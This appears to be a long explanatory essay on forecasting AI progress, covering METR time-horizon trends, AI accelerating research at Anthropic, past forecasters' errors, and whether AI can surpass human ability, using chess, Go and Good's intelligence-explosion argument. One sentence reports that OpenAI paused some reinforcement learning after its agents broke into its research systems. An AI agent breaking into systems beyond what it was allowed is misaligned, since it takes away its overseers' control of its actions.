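| Doubling time | METR's basis for it | Time to grow 33-fold |
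|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | 15 months |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 report | 18 months |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | 22 months |
| 196 days | Models since 2019 | 2 years 8 months |

A sceptic who accepted the table would make forecasts only one to three years later than the optimists'. But the table assumes that performance in real work improves as fast as performance on the benchmark, and Naam says it doesn't. He finds that OpenAI's horizon on real work, at 80% success, grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If the benchmark horizon doubled every 3.6 months and the real-work horizon every 7.2, the real-work horizon would take three years to reach today's benchmark level. After one year, the gap between the two would have grown from 33-fold to more than 100-fold.

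OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. Treat its two-to-four-hour tasks as if they all took 2.8 hours and its four-to-eight-hour tasks as if they took 5.7, and draw METR's curve through the two points for each month:

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

These figures support Naam's claim that the gap is growing, but how fast depends heavily on the success rate used. At 50%, performance on real work is improving only somewhat more slowly than on METR's benchmark. If the working week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra is a 50% horizon, the gap is about 18-fold, and progress on real work would close it in about 21 months. At 80%, closing a 33-fold gap at the measured pace would take eight years.

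The 80% row is much less reliable than the 50% row because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those used to fit it. If agents had completed 48% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October rather than 46%, the 80% horizon would be 26 minutes instead of 16. Still, the pattern makes sense. By October, agents could do many long tasks that they couldn't do in March, but they still failed at some short ones, perhaps because the instructions were unclear or the job needed knowledge that only the researcher had. The 50% row matters more to someone who wants an assistant, while anyone who wants to leave a machine alone with the work needs growth in the 80% horizon, or in one that requires a higher success rate.

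### Is AI speeding up its own development?

All these sums assume that the pace of progress stays the same. It might not if AI systems are already helping to build their successors. METR investigated this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes them at length. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems.)

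METR's staff saw Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and the efficiency of training methods, and internal surveys. They also conducted about 15 interviews. They measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

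METR is confident that Anthropic didn't get this acceleration by increasing its training computation faster than before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but calls that number very uncertain. On the simplest reading, AI supplied about 0.7 of the 0.9 gain when the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, so without AI, Anthropic would still have been going about 1.2 times as fast as before. Most of the help came from AI assisting people rather than working alone.

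Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, and said that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though the companies give it access and free use of their models. It said that the public risk report Anthropic issued in August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

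### Other explanations for the faster pace

Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding about training computation, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Imas and Garicano do not determine how much of the gain came from AI.

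Naam adds that some of Anthropic's progress was catching up with its rivals, which is easier than moving ahead of them. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would make even a normal year look fast by comparison. METR's index consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers, on which models have improved most. But METR says the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

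The apparent acceleration also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included, and outsiders can't test those. It looks much smaller at OpenAI. According to the Russian article on OpenAI's report, the company estimates progress since August 2025 at 16.4 index points a year, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the leading models since late 2024.

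Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures. In informal polls, those who used its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, and a trial it ran in 2025 supports that caution. In the trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with it, according to the summary reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may be no better now at judging how much time they save.

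A survey at OpenAI gives a lower estimate. It asked 101 research staff what share of their team's people they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, each person gets about 1.7 times as much done. Nobody had to make the trade, so this estimate also rests only on opinion.

METR's Thomas Kwa tried to estimate the gain from coding agents by looking at how much code people produce. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, provided that the code was as good and as concise as before, though he noted that some colleagues disagree. For example, if research depended equally on code and on everything else, and everything else stayed the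 same, eight times the code would multiply output by √8, or about 2.8. But it is a big assumption that the code is as concise as before, because AI systems tend to write long-winded code.

### What could hold it back

A person can become 12 times faster at some tasks without the company moving 12 times faster. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 55 of them go 12 times as fast. The project now takes

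45 + 55 / 12 ≈ 50 hours

so it goes about twice as fast. Even if the 55 hours shrank to nothing, the other 45 would limit the gain to 2.2-fold. OpenAI expects this kind of bottleneck, in which the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more and more of researchers' time. It expects computing power to matter more too, because researchers can only test as many ideas as their chips can run.

The same calculation shows why some people expect much faster progress. If AI could speed up 90 of the 100 hours, the project would take 17.5 hours, nearly six times as fast. METR found no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously slow progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because it changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation. Mowshowitz takes the finding as one more reason to expect full recursive self-improvement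 soon, perhaps within a year, though he accepts that bottlenecks could still appear.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written when METR revised its tasks in January, predicted for a different reason that horizons would lengthen more slowly in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been increasing their spending on reinforcement learning quickly because they started from a low base. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of their computing budget, spending on it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The latest doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is a little longer than the 89 days METR measured in January, but given the change of tasks and the wide intervals, the difference is hardly evidence of a slowdown.

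Developers could also slow down on purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do so in September. By then, OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning after its agents broke into its research systems. OpenAI's experience suggests that partial limits have less effect than expected. When it restricted work on its Astra models in August, their share of computing power fell by 59% within a week, but researchers used the freed chips for other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

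Choosing what to work on may be the hardest part to automate. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with an agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said an idea began to work well only after the agent suggested a change. Others complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that needs close checking. One researcher still felt better than the models at judging ideas but had no confidence that this would last.

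## Who has been wrong about AI progress, and in which direction

For about seventy years, people have been predicting what AI will do, and many of the dates they named have passed. Their record is a way to test both sides for bias. If sceptics doubt machines because they don't want to believe in them, they should repeatedly expect too little, while believers swayed by hope or money should repeatedly expect too much.

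### Twenty years from 1965

The first well-known mistakes were optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write one of the first programs that could prove theorems, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. By 1985 companies had programs that gave expert advice on a few narrow subjects, but no machine could hold an ordinary conversation or clean a kitchen.

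Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him. A generation after 1967, computers were only beginning to win at chess.

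Simon and Minsky were extrapolating from real successes. Programs of the 1960s solved algebra problems stated in English and proved theorems in geometry. But these programs relied heavily on searching through combinations, and the number of combinations rises very quickly as a problem grows. Both men also seem to have assumed that once machines could do what people find difficult, they would soon be able to do what people find easy, the mistake that Moravec's paradox describes.

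For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level machines. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whenever the prediction was made. That is soon enough to interest people, but far enough away that few will remember the prediction if it turns out wrong. Experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts, and to those in predictions that had already failed.

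Forecasters' habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead is a good reason to distrust any single date, but it doesn't show that human-level AI will always be twenty years away. Someone who followed that habit in 2012 would have named a year between 2027 and 2037, which no longer looks unreasonable.

### Doubts that failed

Sceptics have made the opposite mistake of underestimating progress. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that only a program with general intelligence would beat everyone at chess. The computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 could do nothing else. That same year, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took 19 years.

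Other doubts were about method. The journalist Robert Wright believed in 1983 that programmers would have to build the connection between words and their meanings into a machine by hand. In an extract from his book in Fortune (2026), he admits that he hadn't seen the alternative, which is for the machine to learn that connection from text alone, as language models do.

In mathematics, experts have recently underestimated AI progress by a wide margin. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, experts in 2022 expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

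We can't use a list like this to estimate how often sceptics are wrong, because sceptics who were wrong make better stories than those who were right. Few people remember those who correctly said in 1965 that AI would take longer than the twenty years Simon predicted.

Hofstadter's case is more informative because he changed his mind in public. He once doubted that the kind of AI enthusiasts predicted would arrive in "the next couple of centuries", a remark that the web forum LessWrong lists as an example of AGI scepticism. In 2022 he published GPT-3's answers to nonsense questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge was carried across Egypt for the second time, as evidence that there was nothing behind its fluency. A year later he told an interviewer that recent progress had overturned some of his deepest beliefs. He now expected machines to overtake people soon, and found this frightening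 and depressing.

Hofstadter didn't want machines to match human intelligence, and his reluctance may have delayed him in accepting that they could. But he did accept it when he thought the evidence had changed.

### The 2022 tournament

Anecdotes are easy to cherry-pick, so it is better to look at groups of people who answered the same questions before anyone knew the outcome. In 2022, 169 experts and *superforecasters* (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions settled so far.

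Four of the questions were about AI. Three covered benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was about the olympiad gold medal. On average, the superforecasters had given what actually happened a 9.7% chance, and experts on the subject had given it 24.6%. For the gold medal, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

One boom in language models produced all four results, so someone who failed to foresee it would get every question wrong. That makes the results closer to one surprise than to four. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives about one in 32,000, but that figure would be damning only if the four surprises were independent.

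The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. So these forecasters didn't underestimate technology in general.

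### Todd's scoring, and two examples

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

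After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, Todd predicted that the best score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the panel expected. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026, more than three years ahead of his forecast.

Todd blames part of this on bad arithmetic. On a hard benchmark, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score has just risen from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who adds two points every six months will expect 10% after another 18 months, while someone who doubles the score every six months will expect 32%, even if both feel the same way about AI. The doubling has to stop eventually, since no score can pass 100%.

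His other large miss was on famous unsolved problems. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve one, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and the median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. A median of 2054 doesn't mean that researchers thought an earlier date impossible. If the chance is the same every year and reaches 50% after 30 years, then the chance of success within the first three years is

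1 − 0.5^(3/30) ≈ 7%

Todd's own forecast for the end of 2027 was 7%. Events with a 7% chance sometimes happen, so this miss alone proves little. It is more serious because it is in the same direction as the other misses.

This scoring calls for some caution. Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so the result supports his view, though he also reports his own mistakes. Most of the questions are about benchmarks and sales, where progress has been fastest. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

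### Believers who expected too little

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* evaluates forecasts made mostly by junior people in AI. Half of the forecasters expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so they were much readier than most groups to believe in AI. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were quite good. On FrontierMath, for example, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median forecasts were too low on a computer security test and too high on SWE-bench Verified.

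Survey respondents greatly underestimated AI revenue. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue (a recent month's sales times twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, which explains only part of the error. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

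Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster now at METR, has underestimated the speed of AI progress more than once. In 2020 she published a report estimating how much computation AGI would need and when developers could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of her assumptions have held up, but that her central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. Nobody can score that forecast yet, because people still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

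Ajeya Cotra's next forecast proved too low within weeks. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that by the end of the year AI agents would be able to finish software tasks that take a person 24 hours, succeeding half the time. The best model then managed about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 by year's end, but she went higher in case progress had sped up, and gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below 40. In February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called her forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by December.

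She didn't rely on the 12-hour estimate, which was very uncertain, but noted that the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. She also argued that long projects are easier to split up than short ones. Four people can't usefully share the work of fixing one small bug, but they can divide a month's work on a shopping website into parts such as the checkout and the stock list. If agents can handle each part and keep good records, they may progress quickly from week-long projects to much longer ones.

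By November, METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week. That is well above Cotra's January guess and well below her revised one, so she may have overcorrected.

### Where the optimists went wrong

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, predicted in 2016 that within about five years computers would read medical scans better than radiologists, and said that hospitals should stop training them. Ten years later, radiologists still have plenty of work. In an interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton gives two reasons. Doctors ordered more scans when reading them became cheaper. He had also based his idea of the job on one former student who disliked people and only interpreted scans, whereas most radiologists do much more.

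Neither reason has much to do with how well a machine reads a scan. Hinton says he was too early about the technology, but his larger mistake was about hospitals. The writer Richard Hanania draws a similar distinction for AI in general in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He says that people who predicted very fast improvement have clearly been right. Others predicted that AI would transform daily life, but he says the growth and job losses they expected haven't happened yet.

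Company leaders look worse if one counts only their boldest statements. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by August, and only the one about an olympiad gold medal had come true in time. The other four were all too optimistic, including Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But five is a very small sample. The site also picks the "loudest" predictions, and people get attention by naming early dates.

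Sceptics can point to such misses. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), Gary Marcus wrote that forecasts of imminent AGI had always been "widely off the mark". He has a case on AGI, depending on the definition, but he has judged narrower forecasts poorly. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of rapid progress in mathematics that happened a year later. Todd reports that Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

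### What people expect now

Current surveys seem to contradict one another wildly, but their authors asked about different things:

| Who answered | What they were asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts on a forecasting panel, April–May 2026 | Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when? | 80% yes; median year 2050 |
| US adults, August 2026 | Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 39% yes |
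| Anthropic staff, August 2026 | The same | 91% yes |
| AI researchers, published in 2025 | Will "scaling up current AI approaches" yield AGI? | 76% unlikely or very unlikely |

The first row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as the person. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

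The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 was 40%. On the same assumption, they gave a 75% chance that it would arrive before 2065, so their overall chance reaches 50% at roughly 2057. They were also forecasting when most of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, and people might take years to agree. A footnote in the same article defines AGI by comparison with the top human performance instead of the 90th percentile.

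The young forecasters in Epoch AI's article gave a median of 2030 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI researchers in a large survey, asked in almost the same words, gave 2047. Since the wording was so similar, the difference must come mostly from who answered.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the Nobel figures. The survey question was about what AI will be *able* to do, so someone could say yes without expecting a prize by 2030. In another survey in September, the public's figure was 44%, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Anthropic's employees have an obvious interest in the answer, but they often try models the public hasn't seen, as ITHome's *Anthropic 内部调查* points out.

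The last row is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, about how AGI might come rather than when. A researcher who expects somebody to find the one missing idea next year would be among the 76%. News reports made the result sound broader. A *New York Times* article quoted in Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* described it as doubt about the methods behind today's technology, without mentioning scaling. The survey also predates most of the progress that surprised forecasters.

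Anyone could therefore expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and AGI in 2050, and still doubt that scaling is enough.

### What the errors reveal

Since about 2022, most groups of forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Human pride could explain this if it makes people unwilling to believe in AI, but that pride presumably existed before 2022, when forecasts didn't show the same pattern. A review from July 2021, cited by Open Philanthropy (2023), looked at 64 resolved questions about AI on a forecasting website and found weak, inconclusive signs that people had expected faster progress than occurred.

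Reliance on base rates is a simpler explanation for much of the record. Forecasters who assume that every technology will improve at a typical pace will underestimate the unusually fast ones and overestimate the unusually slow ones. That fits the 2022 tournament, where the same people underestimated AI and overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture. Wishful thinking fits the result too, because most people would welcome cheap hydrogen more than a machine that outdoes them.

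Fast-growing technologies that people like can help separate these explanations. Official forecasters underestimated the growth of solar power year after year because they expected a steep curve to flatten, and nobody attributes their error to wounded pride. The errors of Todd and Cotra point the same way, since both take AGI very seriously and still guessed too low. Perhaps they have a different motive, because many people who expect AGI soon are also afraid of it. But fearing what machines will do is different from thinking that human minds are special.

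People whose forecasts are wrong because they have poor information should revise them when news arrives, which people who refuse to face a fact don't usually do. Before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was lower than the 24% that o3 scored. Forecasts made after the announcement were much higher, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*. Forecasters have also moved in the other direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that nearly all of the prominent people it tracks either kept their predicted dates for AGI or moved them later during 2025, then moved them earlier in 2026.

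The public may be different. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of Americans and a quarter of Anthropic's staff think today's AI can already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a professional would. Ignorance of current systems therefore can't be the main reason the two groups disagree so much about 2030. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of Americans said AI would *never* manage it, compared with at most 2% of the staff. If human exceptionalism affects forecasts, it most likely affects those answers, because caution about trends would only lead people to predict a later date.

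A series of forecasts by the same people over several years would help to settle the question. When forecasters use news well, nobody can predict which way they will next revise. If someone moves a date earlier five times in a row, they are reacting too little each time. Researchers could then check whether this happens only with forecasts about AI or also with those about batteries and vaccines. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to collect such a series. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts did, while the public hardly changed theirs.

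The other would be an experiment like the ones with labelled poems. Researchers could show people a rising curve, tell half that it is an AI system's score on a reasoning test and half that it is a solar cell's efficiency, and ask everyone to extend it by three years. If people who believe human minds are unique drew a flatter line only when they thought the curve was about AI, that would be direct evidence of reluctance, and caution, ignorance and base rates couldn't easily explain the difference.

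## Whether there is room above the human level

We could predict correctly when machines will match people and still not know whether they will surpass them. How far a machine can surpass people depends on the kind of work as well as on the machine. An adult who knows noughts and crosses never loses, so even a perfect machine can only draw. At chess, machines are already far better than people.

### Why the brain is unlikely to be the limit

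The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution, working within such limits, had produced the best thinking device physics allows. People also vary widely in intelligence, and there is no reason to think the cleverest person ever born is the cleverest possible.

A machine as able as a good engineer would also have some advantages over the engineer. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip goes through billions of cycles. It takes about 25 years to raise and educate an engineer, but only minutes to copy a program. Developers can train a new version on what thousands of copies did, then update every copy. They can also add more hardware, whereas the skull limits the size of a human brain.

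Spending more time on a problem, or putting more minds to work on it, doesn't always lead to better thinking. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. Kasparov won, though he said he had never put so much effort into any other game. The crowd surely played better than most of its members would have alone, but not as well as Kasparov. Similarly, if a machine lacks some important insight, a thousand copies of it may lack it too.

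### Good's intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, described how machines might get better in quality too. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly like this:

1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
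2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

The argument assumes a machine that already far surpasses us, so it can't show that such a machine is possible. But it might be enough to start with a machine that only equalled the best AI engineers, since people could run many fast copies of it to work on its successor. AI already seems to be speeding up AI research somewhat, as METR found at Anthropic, though mostly by helping people rather than by working alone.

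The larger gap is in step 4, because each machine could be better than the last without the series getting very far. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, and each later one adds r times as much as the one before. If r is less than 1, the total gain can never exceed

10 / (1 − r)

which is 20 points if r is one half. If r is 1 or more, the gains have no such limit, and the series continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of chips. Good gave no reason to think that r is at least 1. It depends on whether better designers find improvements faster than the easy improvements run out, and nobody can work that out from the definition of intelligence.

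### From amateur to champion in chess and Go

Games give the clearest record of machines approaching the human level and passing it. Chess players have an Elo rating, which rises when they win and falls when they lose. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player should get this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A chess player with a rating lead of 200 points has an expected score of about 76%, and a lead of 400 points raises it to 91%. Most of the ratings below come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), and the one for 1984 comes from *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*.

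| Year | Best program's rating | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | about 800 | A beginner |
| 1984 | 1631 | Slightly better than an average player (1500) |
| 2006 | 2902 | Slightly better than Kasparov, then the top-rated player (2851) |
| 2020 | 3558 | 676 points above the highest human rating ever (2882) |

Programs therefore took 49 years to go from beginner to champion, including about 22 years to go from average player to champion. They gained about 43 rating points a year before they passed the best human and about 47 a year in the next 14 years. If the human level were close to a natural limit, progress should have slowed there, but it didn't. These figures are rough, because the 1957 rating has no clear source and the later ones come largely from programs playing each other.

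Chess programs are still improving. The 2026 version of Stockfish, the leading program, gained up to 44 Elo points over the previous version, enough to score about 56% against it. Chess must have a ceiling, since nobody can play better than perfectly, and programs show signs of nearing it. The best ones draw so often from the normal starting position that testers use unbalanced openings to get a winner. But even if their current level is close to the ceiling, it is hundreds of points above any human.

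In Go, the last stretch was much faster. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first program to 1968 and finds that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. They took another 30 years to reach the top. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give ratings for the versions of AlphaGo that did it:

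| Version | What it did | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion in October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 in 2017 | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero's rating was more than 1,500 points above those of the best human players, according to *Truth from Zero* (2017). If the Elo formula holds over such a large gap, one of those players would win about one game in 5,600 against it.

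AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only by playing itself. Before each move, it searched ahead and usually found a better move than its neural network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to choose that better move without searching, which made the next round of searching stronger. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on the moves of human experts. It predicted expert moves better than the self-taught network did, but it played worse. The researchers suggest that learning from human examples may limit how well a system can play, and that a system that learns from its own experience can exceed that limit.

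This is a limited kind of self-improvement. The program got better at Go, but it didn't change its learning method, which people had designed. It also had the exact rules of the game and could easily play millions of games (29 million in the longest training run). Exact rules and so much easy practice are seldom available outside games.

### Is intelligence one scale?

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued in a 2017 essay that "smarter than humans" doesn't mean much, because intelligence is many abilities rather than one. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which most people couldn't do, but we wouldn't call it cleverer than us. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney made a related objection in 2026, that people and machines can't be ranked on a common scale, so there is no next level above ours.

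AlphaGo Zero partly supports them, because it didn't learn Go in the order people do. Beginners soon learn about "ladders", long sequences of moves that capture stones across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. It still became much better than any person. We can compare the results because the rules of Go determine who wins.

A superintelligence doesn't need a single scale either. By the usual definition, it only has to be far better than the best people at nearly every kind of intellectual work, taken one at a time. Someone who runs faster, jumps higher and throws further than you is the better athlete, however much each event counts. Kelly could reply that abilities trade off against each other, just as no vehicle is both the best lorry and the best racing bike. That may be true of a single network, but a company can connect several specialised ones. The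 objection is much stronger for work with no agreed standard of success, such as writing a novel or giving marriage advice.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, made a different argument in 2017, against Good's intelligence explosion. He thinks intelligence is always fitted to a body, an environment and a culture, so a better brain alone wouldn't achieve much more. Most people with exceptionally high IQs live fairly ordinary lives. No single human brain has designed anything more intelligent than itself, and our progress towards doing so has been the work of a whole civilisation. Science already improves itself, since its discoveries produce better instruments and methods. Yet Chollet thinks it advances at a roughly steady pace despite an enormous increase in the number of scientists, because the remaining problems get harder.

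This is a good reason to doubt that a single isolated machine could improve itself explosively. But machines don't have to start from nothing, because they can read our books, use our tools and work in large groups. Chollet's argument is also about speed, so it doesn't show that there is little room above the human level. If science keeps advancing at a steady pace, whoever does it will still get a long way eventually.

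### Limits outside the mind

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, think the world limits what extra intelligence can achieve. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and working methods. Narayanan and Kapoor compare machines with people who have good tools, including AI, rather than with unaided people. They expect that in some kinds of work, chance leaves little room to do better than trained people already do.

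Waiting times illustrate the first kind of limit. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, two of them for thinking and eight for laboratory work and trials on patients. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would bring the drug out after eight years, only 20% sooner. Faster thinking can't shorten the wait to find out whether patients are still alive after five years.

A better thinker can choose better experiments. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If a machine could pick candidates so well that half of them succeeded, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, even if each trial took just as long. The gain is limited by how much anyone could predict about a drug before testing it, and nobody knows how much that is.

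In fields where answers are easy to check, however, there was clearly room above the human level. The result of a computer chess game is known within minutes. A computer can also check a proof, which helps explain why AI systems solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 that people had failed to solve for decades.

Chance can make it hard to tell whether there is room above the human level. In fantasy football, players pick a team and score points according to how real footballers perform. Reuters' *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (2026) reports that seven teams run by chatbots averaged 499 points in the first eight weeks of the season. The average human scored 502, and the top 1,000 scored about 75 more than the chatbots. With some 13 million teams in the previous season, many of those at the top must owe their place partly to luck, so their lead in skill is probably smaller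 than their lead in points.

### AI systems against expert forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable prediction that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Forecasting is a good test because the outcomes are unknown when forecasters make their predictions, so no model can have memorised them.

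The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. It uses the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In 2024 the median member of the public still did better than every language model on the benchmark. The institute's later *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the best model had passed the public and scored 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters.

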